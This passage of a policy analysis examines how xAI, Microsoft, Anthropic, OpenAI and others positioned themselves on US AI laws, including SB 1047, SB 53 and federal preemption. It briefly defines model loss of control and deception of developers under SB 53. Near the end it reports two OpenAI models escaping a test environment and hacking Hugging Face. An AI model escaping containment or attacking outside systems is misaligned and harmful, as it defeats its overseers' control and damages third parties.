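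The first suit concerned California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the datasets they trained on. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claimed that the law violated its free-speech rights. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case went on. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a preliminary injunction normally requires a likelihood of winning. The dispute has since reached the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court, where the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports disclosure, arguing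 that large developers keep the public from learning how their systems work.

Musk could oppose this law and support SB 1047 without contradicting himself. Competitors can learn something about how to build a good model from a list of datasets, but the public can learn little from it about whether the model could help make a weapon. Someone worried only about catastrophe might reasonably want developers to publish their safety protocols, as SB 1047 required, but keep their datasets private.

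The Colorado suit is harder to reconcile with the endorsement. On April 9, 2026, xAI asked a federal court to strike down the state's AI Act, a 2024 law against bias in automated decisions. xAI said the act would force it to make Grok reflect the state's views on diversity instead of being objective, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's xAI sues US' Colorado over state's new AI law*. This complaint is compatible with Musk's ideas about safety, because he has long argued that training an AI to be untruthful is dangerous. It also suits xAI's commercial interests, because the company markets Grok as more candid than its rivals.

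Opposing a discrimination law doesn't contradict supporting a frontier AI law, but some of xAI's arguments would apply to more than discrimination laws. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists a Commerce Clause claim that Colorado was regulating companies outside the state and burdening interstate commerce. SB 1047 would also have bound developers in other states. It would have required them to publish documents they might have preferred to keep private, which raises the same compelled-speech question as xAI's Colorado case. The complaint also cites White House orders against state-by-state regulation. If judges accepted these arguments in their broadest form, California might struggle to enforce the kind of law Musk had endorsed.

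Lawyers usually plead every claim that might succeed, so the complaint isn't a statement of xAI's policy on rules for frontier AI. But xAI had other grounds, including vagueness and equal protection, and a company that wanted states to stay free to regulate catastrophic risk had a reason to leave out the Commerce Clause claim.

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit on April 24, its first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the state that postponed xAI's request for an injunction until Colorado had written detailed rules or replaced the act. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) describes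 a law about notice, documentation and consumer rights in automated decisions, due to take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it. The privacy group EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

xAI can't take all the credit for the repeal. Colorado's legislators had already delayed the act because they couldn't agree on how to fix it, and Polis had doubts of his own, which xAI quoted in its complaint, according to KUNC (2026). No court had ruled on the act when the state rewrote it.

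The third suit has the least to do with any theory of AI risk. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology, which adds realistic intimate body parts to a picture of someone, and set a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The law targets a narrow harm, but it applies to suppliers of the technology as well as protecting victims from its users, and xAI supplies an image generator. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted speech based on content and was too broad. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law's signing to sue. The judge didn't assess whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, and xAI appealed the same day.

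The business-model explanation easily accounts for all three suits. California's law exposed information that xAI wanted to keep from competitors, Colorado's threatened to change how Grok answers, and Minnesota's restricted what xAI's image tools may produce. Beliefs about AI risk do little to explain the suits. The suits show that xAI will go to court over rules that affect its products, even a rule against sexual deepfakes that few politicians would want to be seen opposing, but they don't prove that Musk's support for SB 1047 was insincere.

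### "Dario is right"

On September 1, 2026, Musk told ministers at a G20 meeting that new things "must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", and blamed European regulation for slowing progress (Vanguard, *Musk defends AI data centers, slams EU rules at G20*, 2026). SB 1047 would arguably have met that standard, because it would have let developers release a model without state permission. But Musk also called for an environment "relatively free of regulation", which differs sharply from his 2024 comparison of AI to other regulated products. At the same meeting, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked governments to set up safety tests.

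Eleven days later Amodei published his essay on pacing frontier development. Musk shared it within about an hour and wrote, "Dario is right." Altman also agreed, and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the kind of access Amodei proposed. Musk's post contained no promise, and Grech argues that he gave up nothing by writing it. Grech also observes that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the idea by September 17, although President Trump had attacked it in the meantime.

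Musk's commercial interest in a slowdown is mixed, because SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic while xAI competes with it. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* cites a Bloomberg estimate that this made up about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. Agreeing publicly with SpaceX's largest customer could also be a courtesy, so Musk's remark fits fear of AI, competition and courtesy about equally well.

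His later comments don't clarify it. In November, when Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Musk replied that it was a "Brave New World", which could have been approval, alarm or a joke. Rediff's *Brave new world* (2026) also reports that he had spent about $250 million backing Republican candidates for Congress that year. He had many reasons for supporting the party, and AI may not have been among the main ones. But the Republican president opposed the slowdown Musk had just endorsed, and that spending was a far larger commitment than either post.

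Musk controls xAI, so his opinions are a better guide to its conduct than an employee's would be. But a post on X doesn't commit xAI to any lobbying position or any testing of its models, and Musk can change his mind the next day. His endorsement of SB 1047 is reasonable evidence that in August 2024 he was willing to see his company bound by a rule on frontier AI. If xAI had written to Newsom that it could meet the audit and reporting duties, that would have been much better evidence of what the company itself was prepared to accept.

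## Microsoft's proposal for a deepfake fraud statute

On July 30, 2024, while California's legislature was still amending SB 1047, Microsoft asked Congress for laws against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos and voices made with AI. In the foreword to the company's paper, *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content*, Microsoft president Brad Smith singled out three requests. He asked Congress to pass a federal "deepfake fraud statute" and to require AI providers to label synthetic content. He also asked Congress and the states to update their laws on child sexual abuse material and on intimate images shared without consent.

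Smith (2024), in *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*, called the fraud statute one of the most important things the United States could do. Microsoft's labelling request would have put a duty on the company too, so its proposals did not leave the whole burden to criminals.

| Request | Who would bear the duty | What it would require of Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud statute | Anyone who knowingly sends synthetic content in order to defraud | Nothing new |
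| Mandatory labels | Providers of AI tools that make realistic images, video or audio; platforms could not deceptively remove the labels | Label what its tools produce; leave labels intact on LinkedIn |
| Laws on sexual images | Mainly people who make or share the images; under one bill, also AI services that do nothing to prevent them | Make good-faith efforts to block such images |

### The fraud statute

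Microsoft suggested modeling the law on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010, which punishes people who fake the number they are calling from to cheat someone. The new law would apply to anyone who knowingly transmitted synthetic content with intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The Justice Department could prosecute, a federal agency could enforce the civil provisions, and state attorneys general could also bring cases. Penalties could include forfeiture, court orders and criminal punishment. Microsoft also wanted states to remain free to pass their own laws against fraud that uses synthetic content.

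The knowledge and intent requirements would protect the company that made the tool, because it normally knows nothing about the fraud. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required developers to take reasonable care over what other people could do with their models.

It's unclear how much the statute would have added, because stealing money with a cloned voice was already fraud. Microsoft acknowledged that Congress could revise the existing fraud laws instead, but thought a new statute would be more comprehensive. It cited a case in Hong Kong in which criminals used deepfakes of an employee's colleagues on a video call to trick him into sending them $25 million. It also cited $2.7 billion in losses from imposter scams in 2023, but that figure doesn't separate out the scams that used AI.

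Microsoft's advice on enforcement was more self-interested. For robocalls that use AI voices, it preferred enforcement by regulators and attorneys general to class actions, which it said could lead to "conflicting or extreme outcomes". Reasonable arguments support that view, but large companies also have the most to lose from class actions.

### Mandatory labels

Microsoft provided AI systems that can create sophisticated audio and visual content, and it wanted the law to require providers of such systems to use state-of-the-art tools to label that content with provenance metadata. This metadata records where a file came from and whether AI created or edited it.

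The duty would have cost Microsoft little, though, and almost nothing for images it already labelled. Since the end of 2023, it had automatically labelled images that customers made with OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model in Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft Designer and Microsoft Paint. In 2021, it had co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for these labels.

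The labelling duty would still have placed some burden on Microsoft, because it also covered audio and video and because a legal requirement can bring penalties that a voluntary practice doesn't. Microsoft also couldn't have dropped the labels if customers disliked them. But it asked lawmakers to require labelling only as far as was technically feasible and to take the cost of implementation into account, which would have limited the burden.

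Some competitors would have had more work to do, which gives the market-position explanation some support. C2PA had more than 180 members, including Google, so many large companies had access to the same technology. But a small developer that had never labelled anything would have had to start, and a developer of an open-weight image model would have faced a harder problem, because anyone who runs a copy can delete the code that adds the label. However, Microsoft advised Congress not to mandate C2PA's standard or any other specific one, which a company trying to lock in its own technology would be unlikely to do. It still named C2PA as an example of the standards that could define the duty, so many providers might have adopted it anyway.

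Microsoft also wanted to ban the intentional and deceptive removal of labels, which it compared to removing the identification number from a car. It was particularly concerned about large platforms, since a label is useless if a social network strips it out. Meta would therefore have been more exposed to the ban than Microsoft, whose network, LinkedIn, already displayed the labels. But because the removal had to be deceptive, the ban probably wouldn't have covered a website that loses labels by discarding metadata whenever it compresses a photo.

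Labels would do little to stop a determined fraudster, who can remove them or choose a tool that doesn't add them. Microsoft admitted that no disclosure method is perfect. Someone who hears a cloned voice on the phone has no file to inspect, so Microsoft suggested that the government explore standards for phones that could display provenance during a call. Labelling is more useful to honest people who want to show that their material is authentic.

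In the same paper, Microsoft asked for a federal law requiring AI systems to tell people that they are not talking to a human. It approvingly cited a similar requirement in Colorado's AI Act, which xAI sued to block two years later.

### Sexual images

Microsoft's third request mainly targeted the people who make and share the images. It wanted states to criminalise knowingly creating or distributing realistic child sexual abuse material, including images made with AI. For intimate images of adults, it thought prosecutors should have to prove that the offender acted knowingly, but not that they meant to distress the victim. That would make convictions easier than under state laws that require proof that the offender wanted to hurt the victim.

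Microsoft also praised the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, which would have made sharing such images a crime and allowed victims to sue. The bill would also have held AI services accountable, with a liability shield for those that made good-faith efforts to restrict deepfakes. Unlike the maker of an app sold for undressing people in photographs, Microsoft could expect the shield to protect it because it already blocked abusive prompts.

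One of Microsoft's requests would have reduced its own legal risk. Developers need to test whether a model can produce child abuse images, but Microsoft said that federal law gave them no clear basis for doing so safely, and it asked Congress to supply one. The change would also benefit children if the testing led to better safeguards.

### The 2023 licensing blueprint

Fourteen months earlier, Microsoft had proposed a frontier rule that was in important respects stricter than SB 1047, which never required developers to obtain a licence. Its *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Sam Altman's call for licensing the most capable models and supported a new regulator to run the system. Developers would have to notify the regulator of large training runs, look for dangerous capabilities, and have both their own staff and outside experts test the model before release. The regulator would keep control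 after release through monitoring and limits on deployment that depended on the level of risk.

In the blueprint, Microsoft also accepted that the amount of computing used to train a model was an imperfect measure of what it could do, a problem Gavin Newsom later raised when he vetoed SB 1047. It proposed starting with a computing threshold because one was available, then quickly developing a threshold based on capabilities.

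Microsoft wanted the data centres that ran these models to be licensed as well. Operators would have to meet physical security and cybersecurity standards and, in sensitive cases, know who was using the models. They might also have to report computing use that looked like a large training run. These duties would have fallen on Microsoft itself, which had built a supercomputer in Iowa for OpenAI's exclusive use.

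Smith took the proposal to the Senate in September 2023. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported a licensing framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley and told them the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation alone. He also said Congress should replace Section 230, which largely protects websites from liability for what their users post, with rules better suited to AI.

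It's harder to say how much Microsoft was offering to give up. In July 2023, Microsoft promised outside testing for highly capable models that it "may train itself in the future" (Microsoft, 2023). For OpenAI's models, it promised only to refer customers to OpenAI's own test results. This suggests that the model licences would have applied first to OpenAI and affected Microsoft mostly as OpenAI's investor and reseller. The data-centre licences would have cost Microsoft money, but they might also have kept out smaller cloud companies that couldn't meet the standards. Microsoft argued that developers could still choose among several vendors, or build their own data centres if they met the same requirements.

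Technology companies disagreed about creating a new federal regulator. Microsoft supported one, while CNN (2023) named IBM among the opponents. But Altman had called for licensing a week before Microsoft's blueprint appeared, and Smith was supporting an outline whose details Congress had yet to settle. Supporting a bill with deadlines and fines would have been a more credible signal, because Microsoft would have had more to lose.

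### Did Microsoft offer a narrow law in place of frontier rules?

The 2023 documents are evidence against this charge. Microsoft's blueprint proposed both labelling and licensing, and Smith asked for both in his Senate testimony. The 2024 paper therefore developed an idea that Microsoft had earlier proposed alongside frontier rules. The paper was also about synthetic content, so one wouldn't expect it to cover biological weapons or data centre licensing.

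The charge is stronger against Microsoft's later conduct. Microsoft continued its deepfake campaign with *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU* (2025) and a British edition of the original paper. There is much less evidence that it kept working on licensing. When Pielemeier and colleagues compared five companies' proposals in November 2026, the only Microsoft document they listed was the 2023 blueprint. They may have missed something, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft said nothing more about licensing. They also quote Smith as calling the current patchwork "regulation without transparent or complete rules", but he could have said that whether he wanted stronger federal rules or fewer state ones.

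Microsoft's record in Europe is a little better. Its *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (June 2023) supported a European regulatory regime, and in 2025 the company signed the EU's whole code of practice for general-purpose AI, including the safety chapter that xAI also signed. This is only modest evidence that Microsoft supports frontier rules, since the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the code.

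Microsoft kept promoting laws against specific harms in public and did not visibly put the same effort into licensing. That criticism is easier to defend than the claim that Microsoft used deepfake laws to distract Congress from frontier rules, which the evidence here does not establish. Microsoft may have come to think the risks were smaller, decided that Congress would never pass a licensing law, or continued to argue for one in private.

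Microsoft's letter to California's lawmakers about SB 1047 would help settle the matter if its contents were known. The bill's customer checks for cloud computing resembled those Microsoft had proposed in 2023. The charge would be much stronger if Microsoft objected to these checks once a legislature was about to impose them, but would look unfair if Microsoft supported them.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta on deepfake laws

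The companies that opposed SB 1047 were much more supportive of laws against deepfakes. OpenAI supported the NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced the day after Microsoft published its paper. The bill would let people sue over unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Google's YouTube endorsed a revised version in April 2025. Google and Meta also supported the Take It Down Act, which became law the following month. The law criminalised publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request.

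These bills addressed different harms from Microsoft's proposed fraud statute, and it isn't clear what the three companies thought of it. But their support for the bills shows that a company could oppose a frontier rule and still welcome a federal law against some misuse of AI. The Take It Down Act even put a duty on Meta's own platforms. Meta had already supported StopNCII, a service that helps people keep their intimate images from spreading online. Like Microsoft with labelling, it was endorsing a duty close to work it already did.

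Such endorsements reveal little about motive, because a company would probably support a law against sexual deepfakes whether it feared catastrophe or cared only about revenue. A company's position on a narrow law reveals more when the law threatens its product, as Minnesota's "nudification" ban threatened xAI's.

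## California's SB 53 in 2025: Anthropic's endorsement and the others' reservations

In June 2025, the academics Governor Newsom had consulted after vetoing SB 1047 recommended that developers disclose more about their safety work. Senator Wiener then revised SB 53, which he had introduced in January, to follow their advice more closely. The legislature passed it in September, and Newsom signed it on September 29 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. How much a company's support for SB 53 reveals about its motives depends on what the law would have required the company to do.

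### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text, which covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year. A small laboratory with a high-revenue parent company therefore counts as a large developer.

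The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

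A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from its own staff's use of a model. The law sets no standard for any of this. A developer may change its framework at any time but must publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days.

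When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The system cards that laboratories already publish with new models can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

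Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Under the law's narrow definition, stolen model weights or a loss of control count only if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

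The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. These employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law, or that it poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for making these reports anonymously.

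Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The $10 million figure comes from an earlier draft. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about risk, or doesn't follow its own framework. The law sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers.

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as enacted |
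|---|---|---|
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban; the developer publishes a summary of its assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside compliance audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Customer checks by cloud operators | Required | Not required |
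| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Only employees who work on these risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30%, after actual harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

The version of SB 53 dated September 5 was weaker than the summer version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes the legislature made to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature removed the yearly compliance audits that the committee had proposed in July, which would have started in 2030, along with the protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered. It also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped the requirement that developers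 publish their assessments of internal use.

### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill three days later. The company said it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches. It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

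SB 53 closely resembled the law Anthropic had asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it left out the shared liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered to accept then, and Anthropic didn't ask for that liability when it endorsed the bill.

This consistency counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, since a company acting on its beliefs about risk would be expected to hold a stable position. But a company that only wanted light legal duties in both years would have been just as consistent.

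The timing also leaves open whether Anthropic would have endorsed the July version, which had audits and wider whistleblower protection. After the signing, its co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had worked with Wiener to "develop practical safeguards", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Clark did not say which changes Anthropic had sought, and the endorsement did not list them. If Anthropic had pressed for the audits to be removed, its endorsement would look much less impressive.

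In its endorsement, Anthropic did ask for a stronger law. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and thought regulators should be able to update the rules. The bill's opponents had just succeeded in getting the legislature to take a similar power away from the attorney general. Anthropic didn't ask the legislature to restore the audits.

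Anthropic mainly argued that, without a law, laboratories with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. Suppose two developers publish their test results, including the alarming ones, and then one of them stops. It can release its models a little sooner, and customers read worrying findings only about its rival. The rival then has a reason to stop too, even if it would prefer that both of them kept publishing. A legal duty to publish removes the advantage of stopping first.

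That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, but it gives less reason to think the law would improve safety. SB 53 would still let a developer under pressure weaken its safeguards, provided it published the new framework with a justification. The law would make the change visible, and public criticism might discourage it.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

OpenAI made its main intervention four weeks before Anthropic's. On August 11 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom about California's plans for frontier AI without naming SB 53. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements once they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

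Under Lehane's proposal, OpenAI could have met California's requirements without doing anything more than it had already agreed to do. It had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it had agreed to work with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models for capabilities that affect national security.

Some of Lehane's reasons were sound. Writing much the same report for regulators in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels wastes the time of people who could be working on safety. Federal testers can also use classified information that no state has. OpenAI (2025) presented the letter the next day and warned that some of the 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures could produce a patchwork of rules that slowed innovation without improving safety. Lehane also wanted exemptions for start-ups, which SB 53's revenue threshold largely provided.

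But OpenAI's proposed remedy went beyond its complaint about duplicate paperwork. If that had been the only problem, OpenAI could have asked California to accept the documents it prepared for the EU, while leaving the state free to fine a company that didn't follow them. Lehane instead asked California to treat a company's signature as enough to comply. An agreement with a federal testing centre also wouldn't have protected Californian whistleblowers or ensured that the state learned of incidents.

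The legislature gave OpenAI only a small part of what it wanted. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal rule is at least as strict. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates state law. The EU code doesn't qualify as a substitute.

### Meta, Google and the trade groups

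No AI developer is among the registered opponents. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists eight as of September 9, all trade or business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The Assembly committee recorded the first three as opposed unless the bill was amended, and cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

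Accounts differ on whether OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed the bill. GovTech called them among the "largest and most vocal opponents of the bill", while the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, cited Politico in reporting that they didn't oppose it publicly. The official list supports the second account but doesn't rule out private lobbying, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill. The best-documented description of OpenAI's position is that it tried to have its other commitments count in place of the law's duties. No comparable letter shows what Meta wanted before the bill was signed.

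Google's position on SB 53 is unknown. Like Microsoft and xAI, it is missing from the official lists of supporters and opponents. Its silence shouldn't count as neutrality, because The Markup (2025) reported that Google kept quiet about another California bill, the privacy bill AB 566, while paying groups such as the Chamber of Commerce to influence legislation. But that doesn't show that Google asked anyone to oppose SB 53, so its trade groups' positions don't establish its own.

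The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the most detailed case against the bill. It called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and argued that publishing safety information could expose business secrets and show attackers a model's weaknesses. The law allows redactions for both reasons, but a developer has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, which the group thought might itself reveal sensitive information. Other objections were out of date. The group criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs that wasn't in the final bill, and complained about burdens on start-ups, although the framework requirement applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

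Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reported that Newsom was urged to veto the bill by CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, trade groups whose members included some of the developers that spoke well of it after the signing. Such a company gets credit for welcoming the law while its membership fees help fund the opposition, but it may have disagreed with its trade group and lost the argument.

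After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", adding "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Clark said federal standards were still essential but that California had built a strong framework. By then, praise couldn't affect whether the bill became law, and it was a courtesy to a governor the companies would need again. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the Assembly's final vote of 45 to 7, when an endorsement could still have made some difference.

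### If the law only codified current practice

Like Anthropic, other supporters of SB 53 said that it required little that was new. Wiener said in a press release that the bill codified voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The bill's sponsors told senators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", and the legislature wrote a similar finding into the act. They all wanted the bill to pass, so they had reason to make it sound harmless.

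They were right about the published frameworks and system cards, but the law also required incident reports, summaries of internal risks and an anonymous reporting channel, and it attached penalties. The fines are small for a large company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, or about $525,000 an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation would have cost it roughly two hours of revenue.

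Anthropic therefore gave up little by endorsing the bill, and each of the three explanations predicts that it would do so. A company protecting its business would accept a rule it already followed. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would favor a rule it was already prepared for, although Anthropic's own list of similar companies suggests its closest rivals were prepared too. And a company worried about catastrophe would prefer a modest law to no law.

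The endorsement was still some evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a law that doesn't burden a developer today may constrain it later. If Anthropic later wanted to publish less as competition grew, SB 53 would prevent that or at least make the company explain itself in public. Anthropic also took a political risk, since it broke with the industry's trade groups and the White House's AI czar accused it of regulatory capture the following month. These drawbacks were modest, and the company could expect some goodwill in return from legislators and from customers who care about safety.

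If the duties were so light, the resistance to them is harder to explain. Companies ignore most bills, so silence on this one is unsurprising, but OpenAI's letter and the trade groups' campaign took effort.

Fear of setting a precedent best explains the trade groups' opposition. Hardly any members of groups like the Los Angeles County Business Federation, another of the eight opponents, will ever train a frontier model, so they can't have been worried about their own compliance costs. They may have feared that the first American law of this kind would lead to broader ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz came close to saying so when it objected that SB 53 regulated "how the technology is developed". A later legislature could extend that principle to the start-ups the firm invests in.

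Enforcement risk is a better reason for a developer to resist such a law. In February 2026 a watchdog claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't necessary because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also admitted it had no definitive way to measure this and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought OpenAI had failed to follow its framework.

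A company that already followed its safety framework in good faith could still have had a reason to dislike SB 53. Before the law, a disagreement over whether it had followed the framework would have been an argument about how to read a voluntary document. Under SB 53, the attorney general could take that disagreement to court, and the investigation and publicity might hurt the company far more than the $1 million penalty. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise any developer to write its next framework in vaguer terms, which would make the law less useful.

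SB 53 lets developers rewrite their frameworks as long as they do so openly, so losing the freedom to change practice is a fairly weak reason to oppose it. A company that wanted to make such changes quietly would have found OpenAI's proposal attractive, because it would have replaced California's rules with commitments made elsewhere.

OpenAI's later conduct suggests that it didn't object to the duties themselves. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) praised California for establishing "the core disclosure framework" and wanted other states to copy it, though he warned against "policy creep". OpenAI may have mainly feared fifty different state laws in 2025, or it may have lost the argument and wanted to stop the next state from going further.

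### OpenAI's request to strengthen the law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. The month before, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The state's reporting rules did not cover the incident, so OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The July 2025 draft of the bill had counted a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property" as a reportable incident. The legislature later limited this to death and bodily injury, a concession to opponents that may have removed the duty to report the hack.

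OpenAI now wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development. These duties would cost more than publishing a framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI said its own improvements had already brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

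Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. The concern about smaller companies depends on whether California would apply the requirements to every frontier developer or keep the $500 million threshold.

The request resembles Anthropic's endorsement a year earlier, since OpenAI was asking the state to require work it had already begun. Its reason for changing its mind was more concrete, because it had just learned from its own models that a developer can cause serious harm before releasing anything. But it made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when it wasn't clear that the changes could pass in time, and it didn't say whether it would keep monitoring its models in training if the changes failed.

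## The fight over federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

Congress can override SB 53 and other state rules on frontier AI. Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried repeatedly to preempt state AI laws. In June 2026, some House Democrats joined the effort in exchange for federal safety duties. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposals.

The attempts differed both in how many state laws they would have displaced and in what federal rule they offered in exchange.

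| Date | Attempt | Effect on state AI laws | Federal rule offered in exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Freeze on most of them | None |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Federal lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Request that Congress replace many of them | A light national standard with no new regulator |
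| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Three-year freeze on laws about how developers build models | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Override of state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Federal duties in the same areas |

### OpenAI's request and the ten-year moratorium

In March 2025, while the White House was preparing an AI action plan, OpenAI asked for protection from "overly burdensome state laws". Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as proposing a "voluntary partnership" between the federal government and industry. He argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with those laws. The proposal was lopsided because states would have lost power over developers, while developers could choose whether to take part in the federal arrangement.

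Google's submission to the same consultation also asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models.

The companies had some reason to worry. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures. But most such bills fail. The trade group CCIA, which favours a national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine.

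In 2025, congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. Dario Amodei argued against it in *The New York Times* in June. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he wanted a federal transparency standard instead and thought states could pass narrow disclosure rules that the federal standard would later replace. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

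Amodei's article is modest evidence of sincerity. The moratorium would have spared Anthropic from state regulation for a decade, and he opposed it even though it was part of the president's main budget bill. But the federal standard he proposed required little that Anthropic didn't already do, and he never opposed preemption as such. In 2025 he was willing to let a federal disclosure law override state laws, though a year later Anthropic asked for much more in return for preemption.

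### The executive order and the White House framework

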